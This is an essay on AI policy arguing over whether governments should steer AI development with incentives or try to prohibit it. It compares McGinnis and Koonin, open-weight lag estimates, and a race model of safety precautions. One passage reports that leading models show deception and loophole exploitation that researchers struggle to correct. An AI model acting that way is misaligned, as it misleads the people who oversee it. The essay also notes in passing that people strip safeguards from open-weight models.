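# Steering AI development with incentives instead of trying to halt malicious development

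## The argument for steering rather than stopping

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through laws and public policies that promote useful AI systems and limit the harm AI can do, including deliberate harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that criminals, terrorists and authoritarian regimes would adopt AI much as they had adopted electricity and computer networks, because a general-purpose technology eventually becomes easier to use than to avoid.

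Governments can try to prevent anyone from building a given kind of AI system, using bans, treaties or rules that deny developers an input such as advanced chips. They can also steer developers by changing what they gain or lose from building one kind of system instead of another, using research grants, government purchasing or rules about who pays for damage. Supporters of steering usually also want public money for defences against harmful AI.

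The law professor John McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, and the former US energy official Steven Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, both argue that governments should prefer steering. The general argument has five steps:

1. Some states, companies or individuals will not comply with a prohibition, either because it does not reach them or because they ignore it.
2. A few such non-compliant actors are enough to cause the harm.
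3. Prevention therefore fails.
4. Incentives can shift most AI development towards benign systems, meaning systems whose training and safeguards keep them from harming people.
5. Benign systems will then contain the harmful ones that remain.

### Evidence and assumption in the premises

History supports the empirical claim that some actors will break or escape a prohibition. *Differential Technology Development* reviews past attempts to ban or control technologies and finds none that was fully effective. American export limits on encryption broke down in the 1990s because algorithms and code spread so easily. Drug production and use remain widespread after decades of prohibition. But some bans in the same survey largely held. In 1995 states agreed to outlaw lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle, and most countries banned human reproductive cloning, which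 few people wanted.

Sandberg argues that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the rewards are large, or when many parties are involved. AI is in high demand and has many developers. In 1975, by contrast, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California backed a moratorium on some genetic engineering. According to Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, that pause worked at a time when the important players were few, known and transparent. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points to the geopolitical benefits of AI development as a reason for states to hold back from regulating it. Of Sandberg's conditions, infrastructure is the least clear for AI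 because it varies with the system. Training the most capable models takes huge data centres, while modifying a published model takes far less.

Whether a few hold-outs are enough depends on the technology. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) contrasts ozone-destroying chemicals, for which an imperfectly enforced rule may suffice, with self-replicating destructive nanobots, for which a single breach could end humanity. AI systems could resemble either. A system that writes fraudulent emails is like the chemicals, because the harm rises and falls with the number of offenders. A system that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus would be closer to the nanobots. The premise that a few hold-outs are enough is therefore an assumption about particular systems, and a writer who relies on it should say which ones.

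The conclusion "prevention therefore fails" follows if failing means leaving some risk in place, but not if it means achieving nothing worth the trouble. If ten actors want to break a ban and two do, some risk remains, but the ban has stopped the other eight.

Whether incentives influence developers is also an empirical question, and few people dispute that they have some influence. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists the market, liability law and regulation as the usual sources of pressure towards safe products, along with motives other than profit, and warns that competition between companies can affect how much each one invests in safety. But the premise requires incentives strong enough to change how most developers behave.

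Containment is the premise with the least evidence. It requires what McGinnis calls a "head start", a lead in capability that lets benign systems detect or counter harmful ones. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI*, the writer David Brin (2023) wants incentives that would make the top AI systems separate rivals, competing under rules and referees. He argues in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* that this is needed because soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs that cheat.

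*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers some formal support. In its model, large organisations defend with the newest capabilities, while the threat comes from small organisations that lag T years behind. If capabilities grow at a rate g each year, the defenders' advantage is proportional to (1 + g)^T. With a ten-year lag, growth of 3% a year gives a factor of about 1.34 and growth of 5% gives about 1.63, so faster science favours defence. This result holds if AI gives small organisations part of what they lack, but if it gives them all of it, the lag disappears and faster science no longer increases the defenders' advantage. The model also assumes that the defenders are at the frontier, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute.

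*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a different reason for pessimism about defence. Defence would have to work in every relevant domain and against every kind of weapon of mass destruction, and some future technologies may be much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. The paper still allows that accelerating defence might avoid some of the risks.

### Malicious and reckless developers

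A malicious developer builds or adapts an AI system to do harm, while a reckless developer intends no harm but skips safety work to save time or money. Both can cause the same disaster, but they respond differently to policy.

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, makes a similar distinction for technology in general. Some dangers arise because a destructive capability spreads so widely that it reaches the small fraction of people who would use it whatever the cost to themselves, for example out of ideological hatred or delusion. If the technology is destructive enough, deterrence is inadequate even if the authorities catch every perpetrator. Other dangers arise because ordinary people and governments face bad incentives. Global warming, for example, would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people able to drive did.

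Reckless AI development is a problem of bad incentives. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) describes it as a race in which taking precautions costs more and slows a developer down, so a reward or penalty can in principle cancel the advantage of cutting corners. A grant or tax credit will not deter someone who wants to cause a catastrophe, but less extreme malicious actors may respond to incentives. An extortionist wants money and may give up if the work becomes too expensive, and a government that builds a cyberweapon may bargain over it.

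The argument for steering is vulnerable here because it relies on two different groups. The case against prevention rests on malicious actors, who will never comply, while the case for incentives rests on developers who would prefer to be safe if safety were rewarded. Even if incentives worked perfectly and eliminated recklessness, the malicious developers would remain, and only containment would be left to deal with them.

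Incentives can hinder malicious actors indirectly, because those actors often depend on what other people build. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies that train their systems to refuse requests that would aid terrorism, and identity checks that let a company cut off a customer who keeps trying to get round the safeguards. An incentive that leads a careless supplier to adopt such measures hinders a malicious customer whom the incentive would not have influenced directly. Prohibition also has a similar weakness, since to a large extent it influences the same law-abiding people that incentives do. Sandberg observes that bans restrain research and commerce more than the technology itself, because criminals are already breaking the law, while researchers want funding and prestige and businesses fear lawsuits.

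### Changing payoffs and aiming at zero

Regulation is one way to create incentives, rather than an alternative to them. Fines and prison sentences are incentives, and so are liability rules, which make whoever causes damage pay for it.

*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) provides a better pair of terms. The website Living Economics summarises a price as a cost for doing what the law permits, and a sanction as a punishment for doing what it forbids. Many people treat a parking fine as the price of a convenience. A fine for drunk driving is different because drivers are not meant to weigh it against the pleasure of the evening and decide how often to offend.

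The same contrast matters for AI. A policy can change payoffs and accept whatever amount of the activity results, or it can aim at zero. A charge on every release of an untested model lets a rich company pay and release, while a criminal ban forbids the release however much the company would pay. The two can look similar in the text of a law, and a fine that is small relative to the profits at stake will work as a price even if the legislature meant it as a sanction.

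Liability is less effective at steering people and firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause, a problem Shavell (1986) analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose a company has $50 million in assets and no insurance, and its system has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, but the company can lose only its assets, so its expected bill is $500,000. A $2 million precaution that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society but not for the company. The gap between the expected damage and the company's expected bill grows with the size of the possible disaster. Grants and purchasing conditions avoid this problem because they act before any harm occurs.

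### Differential technological development

Differential technological development connects incentives with containment. Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* as a strategy of slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the hazards of other technologies. Even if someone will eventually build everything that can be built, the order matters, because a world that has the vaccine before the engineered virus is safer than one that gets the virus first.

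Sandberg distinguishes three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology, such as by fitting nuclear weapons with locks against unauthorised use. Defensive technologies reduce the damage it can do, for instance by hardening the systems it might attack. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does compared with coal. For AI, the obvious candidate is alignment research, which tries to give systems goals that do not conflict with human welfare.

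Speeding up protective technologies has the practical advantage of not requiring everyone to agree. If many groups could each release something dangerous, and each judges the danger independently, the chance that at least one misjudges it approaches certainty as the number of groups grows. The same arithmetic helps protective work, because one willing funder can be enough to start a project that all the others turned down. However, Sandberg thinks this approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and mix good with bad. AI is highly general-purpose, and a program that helps defenders find software flaws will also help attackers find them.

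Half of differential technological development consists of delay, so it is not the same as steering. Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, include halting a risky technology among the options. According to *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), delay gives institutions time to adapt and researchers time to find remedies. The paper also sketches a version of its model in which a harmful technology can become safe over time, at a rate that stays the same or falls as its use spreads. On that assumption, it is worthwhile to work on remedies while use of the technology is still limited. Bostrom (2019) argues that changing the order in which technologies arrive cannot by itself solve the problem if destruction stays easier than protection.

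### Ten hostile actors

A calculation with invented numbers shows how prevention and defence can combine. Ten hostile actors each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 40%.

| Policy | Hostile actors | Chance for each | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
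| None | 10 | 5% | 40% |
| Prevention removes half the actors | 5 | 5% | 23% |
| Defences halve each actor's chance | 10 | 2.5% | 22% |
| Both | 5 | 2.5% | 12% |

In this example, prevention removes more than two fifths of the risk even though half the hostile actors ignore it. Prevention is therefore worth something even if, as the argument for steering holds, a few non-compliant actors are enough to cause the disaster. Defences reduce the risk by about as much, and the two together reduce it further. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes the same point with the Swiss cheese model, in which every layer of protection has holes but a threat must get through all the layers.

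Prevention alone cuts the risk by about 17 percentage points, but it cuts only about 10 more once the defences are in place. This smaller gain matters because the example leaves out the burden prevention places on people who would never have done any harm, as well as the money and upkeep that defences need. A government that can afford only one of the two cannot use the table to choose between them.

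Independence is a strong assumption as well. Suppose all ten actors rely on the same software flaw, so that either all of them succeed or none does. The chance of disaster is then 5% whether there are ten actors or five. Removing half of them does not reduce the risk, but a defence that halves the chance of success reduces it to 2.5%.

Hostile actors also differ in how dangerous they are. If one has a 40% chance of causing a disaster and the other nine have almost none, a ban that removes five of the nine barely reduces the risk. This is a realistic worry because the actors a ban deters most easily are probably the least determined.

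Bostrom's 2019 paper gives another reason for caution when nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be. Civilisation might fall only if thousands of people misused it, or one person might be enough. If the plausible thresholds for collapse are spread evenly over several powers of ten, halving the number of would-be destroyers would seldom change the outcome, because a factor of two covers only about a third of one power of ten. Bostrom estimates that halving the group would cut this kind of risk by perhaps 5% or 10%. By the same reasoning, a defence that stopped half of all attempts would do no better.

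## Two proposals: McGinnis in 2010 and Koonin in 2026

McGinnis wrote when American legal scholars had published little about AI. By the time Koonin wrote, state legislatures had introduced about 370 AI measures in a single year. Both prefer steering to prevention, but they differ over what a government should support. Koonin also keeps some prohibitions of a kind McGinnis thought unenforceable.

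### Joy's call for relinquishment

McGinnis was answering Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In a 2000 magazine article, Joy argued that humanity should give up developing some technologies, including intelligent robots, because machines or organisms that copy themselves could escape human control. Joy called this "relinquishment", which also meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

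Joy had rejected defence because he thought a shield against such technologies would not be ready in time, and building one would be about as dangerous as the threat itself. He took hope from the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. These weapons took enormous effort to create, but terrorists and hostile states could then copy them easily, so the country was safer not developing them. Joy wanted inspections of the new technologies on an unprecedented scale, and something like a Hippocratic oath for scientists and engineers.

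The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied within months. *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) called the technologies inevitable and proposed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment. Joy's precedent is also less encouraging than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons but secretly kept a large programme. Joy's point about copying still holds, though, and it is a problem for anyone who wants the most responsible country to develop a dangerous technology first.

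### Why relinquishment would fail

McGinnis considers two ways to put relinquishment into law. A single country could give up AI research, or all countries could agree to give it up.

McGinnis thinks no major power would stop developing AI alone, because computing has become too useful in war. The United States, for example, had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007. If the United States did stop, hostile states would have more reason to develop AI, since they would no longer face their strongest competitor. McGinnis adds that the United States gains more than other countries from world peace, so it has an incentive to protect it. Much of the essay depends on this view of American power, and readers who don't share it will find the case for an American lead weaker.

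A global agreement would face the same obstacles that nuclear disarmament has faced with Iran and North Korea, and compliance would be harder to check. Building a nuclear bomb takes relatively few technologies and a lot of infrastructure, whereas there are many routes to advanced AI, some still undiscovered. McGinnis wrote that AI research "can be done in a garage", and institutions no richer than colleges were doing it at the time. He doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents, who would be giving up very profitable inventions.

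He also thought Joy's oath would fail. Many scientists would refuse it because they did not share Joy's forecasts, and governments would not let their scientists honour it. Private industry would pay people to ignore it. Even a scientist who wanted to keep the oath could not tell which discoveries would eventually lead to dangerous AI.

The garage argument is now stronger against a ban on adapting models for malicious use than against limits on frontier development. The image of a garage no longer fits the training of frontier models, though experts dispute how reliably an outsider could detect a training run. It still fits someone who downloads an open-weight model and strips out its safeguards.

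### Grants for friendly AI

McGinnis instead proposes public support for "friendly AI", a term he took from the Singularity Institute, an early research group on the risks of advanced AI. He defines it as AI that will not use its autonomy to endanger humanity.

McGinnis thinks such systems are possible because AI need not have human motives, though people who fear it tend to imagine that it would. Evolution favoured animals that put their own welfare first, but AI need not come from any process like evolution. He allows that a developer might breed systems by pitting versions against one another, or that a drive for power might emerge unplanned from some line of research. He thinks the more likely danger is a system that is indifferent to people and harms them while solving some other problem. He considers indifference easier to cure than malice, because programmers could make a system weigh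 human values.

This now looks too optimistic. Developers train a modern AI system and then test how it behaves, rather than writing values into it line by line. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) lists deception and the exploitation of loopholes among the faults that researchers struggle to correct even with full access to leading models.

McGinnis chose grants because so little was known about how to make AI friendly. He thought the government lacked the clear list of requirements it would need to write detailed rules, and the clear definition of a friendly system it would need to offer a prize. Research that he cites recommends that a prize have a difficult but feasible objective, a measurable goal and an impartial judge. A prize for a battery that stores a given amount of energy could meet those conditions, but a prize for a system that will never decide to harm anyone could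 not, because a system might pass every test and still harm someone a year later.

Peer-reviewed grants require less advance knowledge. McGinnis based his proposal on the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research in the United States. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would compare proposals and choose those that advanced AI and had suitable safeguards. A panel can judge that one proposal is more promising than another without a final definition of friendliness, and it can change its mind in the next round. McGinnis wanted the programme to start small and grow once there was evidence that it advanced friendly AI.

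That last condition brings back the problem that grants were supposed to avoid, since showing that the programme works requires a way to measure friendliness. Under this design, the government also pays for progress in AI, not only for safeguards. If the safeguards fail, or if someone copies the system and removes them, the government will have sped up the technology that Joy feared.

McGinnis had another reason for public support. He expected AI to help governments judge the risks of other fast-moving technologies, such as nanotechnology, and to act as a "fire alarm" for dangers that people would otherwise miss. This benefit would be worth paying for even if friendly AI were never needed against a hostile system.

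McGinnis devotes very little of the essay to containment. He writes that if friendly systems "maintain a head start in calculating power", they can help find ways to prevent the dangers of other AI. He does not say how long the head start must last or what the friendly systems would do with it, and he concedes that success is not guaranteed.

### Three constraints on prevention

Koonin first separates the use of AI from its development. Rules on use govern how banks, hospitals and police forces within a country apply AI, and he accepts that such rules are feasible. Development means the research and large-scale training that produce more capable models. He complains that speaking of "regulating AI" as a single project makes rules on development look practical because rules on use are.

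Koonin argues that three constraints limit what any government can do about AI development. One is verification, because inspectors have too little to inspect. He ranks technologies by how easy they are to detect. Nuclear weapons are the easiest, because enrichment plants show up on satellite images and inspectors can count uranium. Biological weapons are in the middle. They need only a good laboratory, but suppliers can spot dangerous DNA orders, and a government that vaccinated its whole population against a rare disease would give itself away. AI is the hardest to detect, because a data centre training a language model looks much like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy a finished model across a border in seconds.

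Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), built on rented computers. This is well below today's frontier. The example supports the claim that outsiders could miss a modest system, but Koonin says his subject is the frontier, where training runs are far larger.

National self-interest is the next constraint. Koonin argues that states comply with agreements when compliance demands little of them and defect when it demands a lot. He points to climate treaties, which have fallen well short of their ambitions, and expects AI to be harder because it brings military power as well as wealth. The rules would also bind democracies more tightly, because courts, journalists and open research would expose a democracy that cheated, while an authoritarian state could treat the rules as optional. Some of his evidence is less bleak, since he says that efforts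 against the spread of nuclear weapons slowed it where the United States and its allies kept up the pressure.

The breadth of AI's benefits makes restraint hard to sustain domestically. Most states gave up little when they decided not to build nuclear weapons. A state that limited AI development would give up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug discovery and higher crop yields, so Koonin expects opposition from oncologists, farmers, teachers and software developers. He thinks Americans who are hostile to AI object mainly to its uses and energy demand, rather than to the country's position at the frontier. This constraint is a political forecast, and public opinion could change it more easily than the other two constraints.

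### An agenda for shaping development

Koonin concludes from these constraints that policy should move "from prevention to shaping". His first recommendation is that governments say openly what they cannot control. He thinks they will otherwise burden the companies that comply and give the public an illusion of safety.

Within the United States, Koonin would require frontier developers to keep detailed records of what their models can do, how they performed in safety tests and what went wrong. A government body could read these records in confidence. He prefers this to requiring approval before release, which he rejects because it implies a power to stop the technology. He borrows from bank supervision, where examiners stay in regular contact with a bank and can demand repairs before a problem becomes a public crisis. But he notes that a bank cannot easily escape its supervisor, because it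 needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, while an AI company could move abroad or publish its model. He also warns that record-keeping can become "compliance theater". A presidential order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary arrangement for sharing models with federal evaluators, so his proposal would go further than current federal policy.

Koonin would also spend public money to protect power grids and other critical infrastructure, build the capacity to detect and counter hostile AI, and secure the weights of advanced models (their parameter files) against theft. He compares this to civil defence, which assumes that an attack may come and tries to limit the damage.

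Another use of public money is interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network has learned and how it will behave in new conditions. Koonin argues that companies underinvest in it because everyone benefits from the results. Of his proposals, this is the most similar to McGinnis's grants. It could also ease the verification constraint by letting inspectors examine how a model works.

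Koonin's most contentious recommendation is that the United States should treat leadership in frontier AI as a goal in itself. If someone will build highly capable AI no matter what any one government does, he would rather it be companies in democracies, with safety researchers and some duty of openness. He calls regulation that slows Western developers without equally slowing others "strategic abdication".

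Finally, Koonin proposes narrow international bans on lethal weapons that no human effectively controls, on using AI to design chemical or biological weapons, and on using it to attack the systems that command nuclear forces. In each case the harm is severe and the legitimate uses are few, so he thinks democracies and some authoritarian states might both see an interest in restraint. McGinnis had dismissed even a treaty limited to AI weapons as a "nonstarter". He argued that robots could make war less destructive, partly because an army with no soldiers at risk could more easily use non-lethal force.

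### DNA screening as a template

Koonin's template for a workable prohibition is the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Laboratories often order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, which can compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and refuse or investigate a match. Few customers have a good reason to order those sequences, so the check places little burden on honest researchers. Suppliers can enforce the check because the material passes through them.

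AI is already weakening this check. Koonin warns that AI tools reduce the expertise needed to make a dangerous pathogen and can help design new sequences that might not match any in existing databases. A supplier that looks only for known sequences could approve an order for a new one with the same effect.

The template is also harder to transfer than he suggests. DNA screening works because a supplier sees the suspicious order before filling it. Koonin says elsewhere in the paper that AI offers "no sequence to flag", and that outsiders cannot tell the training of a dangerous system from that of a commercial one. If so, a system designed to optimise a pathogen would be as hard for an inspector to identify as any other forbidden system. A model that designs vaccines may need much of the same knowledge as one that optimises pathogens.

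Koonin's prohibitions make more sense as limits on use and on physical products. A weapon that selects and kills people has to exist as hardware. An attack on a nuclear command system is a use of AI that investigators may be able to trace. Making a pathogen designed by AI still requires a laboratory, and often a DNA supplier, where screening can catch it. On this reading his distinction between use and development holds, but AI policy then depends partly on DNA screening, which gives lawmakers little help in working out how to ban a kind of model.

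Koonin also mentions an open letter in which leading AI executives called for stricter rules on DNA sequences. He notes that the letter does not address whether biosecurity rules should apply to AI companies. Rules for DNA suppliers alone would make that industry, rather than AI companies, pay for prevention.

### What each proposal rewards

McGinnis would reward a research project for combining progress with safeguards. Koonin would reward interpretability and defensive work, but he would also support American leadership by backing companies based on where they are and how their country governs them. An American developer that cut corners on safety would still count towards the lead. Koonin's reporting requirement is meant to address this, so the proposal depends heavily on whether officials read the records and act on them.

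The two also mean different things by leading. McGinnis wanted friendly systems to be ahead of unfriendly ones, while Koonin wants American and allied developers to be ahead of their rivals. The two goals coincide only if the leading companies build benign systems, which neither author can guarantee. McGinnis did think advanced industrial nations could be trusted more than others with military AI, particularly if they had a friendly AI programme under way.

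A modest grant programme might have influenced the field in 2010, when universities did much of the research, but private investment has since changed the problem. Abiri reports $109 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024. No grant panel could give its preferred project a lead in computing power over companies funded on that scale. Grants can still fund research that those companies then use, so Koonin's interpretability funding is easier to defend today than a public project to build the winning system.

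Other recent writers also think slowing AI is futile. Sexton, in *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, written for the American think tank Third Way, calls regulating AI to slow it "a fool's errand". He wants lawmakers to assume that international AI development is basically anarchic, to fund the agencies that protect infrastructure, and to criminalise specific abuses such as AI-generated sexual images of children. He also opposes legal limits on open-source AI, which is hard to reconcile with keeping a lead over China because Chinese developers can use published American models too.

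Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, agree with Koonin that China would cheat on a treaty and that nobody could verify one. But while Koonin says AI lacks the physical chokepoints that made earlier controls work, they say the United States and its allies hold several, including advanced chips and chipmaking tools, and should deny them to rivals while developing AI "as quickly as possible". They estimate that these chokepoints will remain useful for five to ten years. The estimate comes from a section that they say Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote and they edited.

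### How long a head start lasts

A head start has to last long enough for defenders to benefit from it. Comparisons with open-weight models are a good test of this, because malicious developers can download and alter those models.

The gap seems to have shrunk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) quotes a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) puts the delay at often less than a year and leaves open whether it will grow or shrink. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight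 model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The trend could reverse. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, may push Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Measuring the gap by public scores also leaves out the time a developer has a model to itself before release.

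*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes the calendar lag from the catch-up time. The calendar lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's present capability, which is roughly what Raschka measured. The catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. In the paper's model, the follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap each month.

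A simplified version of the paper's model shows how diffusion helps a follower catch up sooner. The leader starts six units of capability ahead, and the follower's own research adds one unit a month, rather than speeding up over time as it does in the paper. If the leader stops and diffusion closes the gap at a monthly rate δ, the follower catches up after ln(1 + 6δ)/δ months. This takes 4.7 months when δ is 10% and 3.4 months when it is 30%, compared with six months without diffusion.

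To hold its six-unit lead instead, the leader must add 1 + 6δ units a month. That is 1.6 times the follower's own research pace at 10% diffusion and 2.8 times at 30%. In this model, the leader can keep a lead indefinitely, but only if its research stays faster than the follower's.

Whether three months is enough depends partly on how fast AI improves. In the model from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, capability must more than triple every year for a 93-day lag to give defenders the same advantage as a ten-year lag at 3% yearly growth. Some measures of AI improve that fast. Abiri cites a 280-fold fall in the cost of running models between late 2022 and late 2024, although falling costs help attackers too.

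Defenders also have to turn their better models into protection. Dodge and Hochberg describe how Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The company gave a select group of defenders privileged access. Dodge and Hochberg object that this only delayed the offensive capability. But any head start only provides a delay, which is valuable if software makers write the fixes and their customers install them in time. A browser that updates itself may need days, but a hospital with old equipment may need years, so a 93-day head start is too short for the hospital however capable the defenders' model is.

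### The "Regulation Sacrifice" objection

Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". He cites McGinnis as advocating support for friendly AI under light rules. The label fits Dodge and Hochberg better than Koonin, who would impose reporting requirements on American companies, but all of them are reluctant to let rules slow the leader.

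Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation causes a serious delay, and arriving first makes a country safer. He disputes the first condition by citing a ranking based on users' preferences, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap on a well-known test of general knowledge fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 within a year. Test scores exaggerate this convergence because a leader close to full marks has little room to improve, so the follower closes the gap in points even if it is still well behind on harder work. Measuring the lag in days avoids some of this problem and also shows a short lead.

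His evidence that regulation causes little delay is weaker. He notes that the median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. That shows that better-run reviews are faster, but not that a review is faster than no review. He also cites a British scheme that let financial companies test products under supervision. Companies that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but stronger firms may have been more likely to apply and finish.

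One of Abiri's Chinese examples also supports the opposing argument. A mandatory security assessment reportedly delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months, roughly twice the lag that Raschka measured. Abiri uses the case to show that China regulates too, and notes that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. A badly designed rule could therefore erase the leader's whole lead, though well-designed rules may cause little delay.

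Abiri's main point on security is the one Joy made about biological weapons, that rivals do not have to invent a dangerous system if they can steal, download or imitate one. A country that races to the frontier without safeguards may produce the capability that its enemies use a few months later. He concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as secure infrastructure or a breakthrough in defence.

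McGinnis and Koonin could best reply by starting from that concession and arguing that a series of short leads would be enough, provided that each lasts long enough for defenders to prepare for what is about to spread. Rapid diffusion also makes unilateral restraint less attractive, because a leader that paused for a year would probably fall behind several rivals.

This reply justifies having a lead but not dropping the safeguards. If defenders have only three months, it matters a great deal that developers test a model before release, protect its weights and warn the people who must repair their systems. A policy of pure speed would include none of these measures, while Koonin's agenda covers two of them through record-keeping on safety tests and protection for weights.

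### Whether keeping the lead feeds the race

Abiri argues that it does, through a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. He quotes the American senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China by out-innovating it rather than by adopting European-style rules. He also quotes China's president, Xi Jinping, who told officials in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In its 2023 rules for generative AI, China dropped a general licensing requirement that had been in the draft but kept its controls on content. Abiri admits that the evidence about China is circumstantial, because Beijing does not debate such decisions in public.

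A defender of Koonin can answer that the race would continue anyway. China published a plan in 2017 to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and companies also race for profit. Koonin mentions a companion paper by the historian Niall Ferguson, who thinks the race is so dangerous that the United States and China should negotiate AI arms control. Koonin regards a comprehensive treaty as futile, so he has to accept the race and try to improve the odds of a good outcome.

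Diffusion also affects how fast other countries advance, whatever their motives. In the simplified model above, with 10% diffusion and a constant gap, the leader and the follower both advance by 1.6 units a month, although the follower's own research supplies only one. If the leader slows down, the gap narrows, there is less to copy, and the follower eventually slows to one unit. American restraint would therefore slow other countries somewhat, even if their governments changed nothing, but it would not stop them, and the United States would lose its lead. Someone who fears highly capable AI no matter who has it might accept that trade, but someone who mainly fears China having it would not.

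The lead also helps less if customers prefer cheaper models. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. If most of the world runs the follower's models, the benign systems at the frontier may not be the ones people use, even if they are ahead. The leading companies may also earn less from staying ahead. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model roughly halved, from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. In its model, this narrowing makes a company's existing AI lose value faster and widens the difference between what society gains from proprietary capability and what its owner earns.

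A government can protect a lead by helping its companies go faster or by making their work harder to copy. In the simplified model, cutting diffusion from 30% to 10% a month lets the leader keep the same six-unit gap while advancing 1.6 units a month instead of 2.8, and the follower slows down too. Securing model weights, which Koonin includes under defence, would therefore accelerate the race less than speeding up research would, but it would not prevent rivals from copying models that companies choose to publish.

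## Rewards and penalties in models of an AI race

McGinnis and Koonin both rely on developers responding to incentives, but neither works out how large an incentive would have to be, or whether a reward would be more effective than a penalty. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can answer both questions for a simplified race. The most directly relevant model is in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*.

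### A race between two developers

Two teams compete to be the first to dominate a market with an AI system. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions or skips them. A safe team moves at speed 1 and needs W rounds on average to finish, while an unsafe team moves at a higher speed, s. The winner receives a prize B, and teams that finish together split it. A team that always skips precautions has a probability p_r of losing everything it has earned in a disaster.

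The model also includes small earnings from products sold along the way and a small cost for precautions. Neither matters much when the prize is large, so the arithmetic here leaves them out.

Suppose that unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5) but have a 60% chance of losing whatever they win (p_r = 0.6), that the prize is worth B = 10,000, and that a safe team needs W = 100 rounds to finish. The model counts payoffs per round. Two safe teams finish together after 100 rounds and split the prize, so each earns 50 a round. Two unsafe teams finish in two thirds of the time, so each team's half of the prize is worth 75 a round, but each has only a 40% chance of keeping its half, which reduces its expected payoff to 30. When a safe team races an unsafe one, the unsafe team takes the whole prize, which is worth 150 a round, or 60 after allowing for the risk, and the safe team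 gets nothing.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| A safe team earns | 50 | 0 |
| An unsafe team earns | 60 | 30 |

Both teams would be better off if both were safe (a payoff of 50) than if both were unsafe (30). But each team earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does.

The paper models a population of teams that tend to copy whoever is earning more and occasionally try something else, rather than assuming that teams work this out. To predict which behaviour spreads, it uses a test called risk dominance, which compares what each behaviour earns against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This is equivalent to comparing the row totals in the table, which are 90 for unsafe development and 50 for safe development, so most teams end up skipping precautions.

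The same steps give the general thresholds. Two safe teams earn B/2W each and two unsafe teams earn (1 − p_r)sB/2W each, so teams do better with safety when p_r is above 1 − 1/s. The risk-dominance test compares what safe and unsafe teams earn in total against one safe rival and one unsafe rival. An unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, so its total is three times what it earns in an unsafe pair. A safe team earns nothing against an unsafe rival, so its total is only what it earns in a safe pair. Safety therefore spreads only when p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s).

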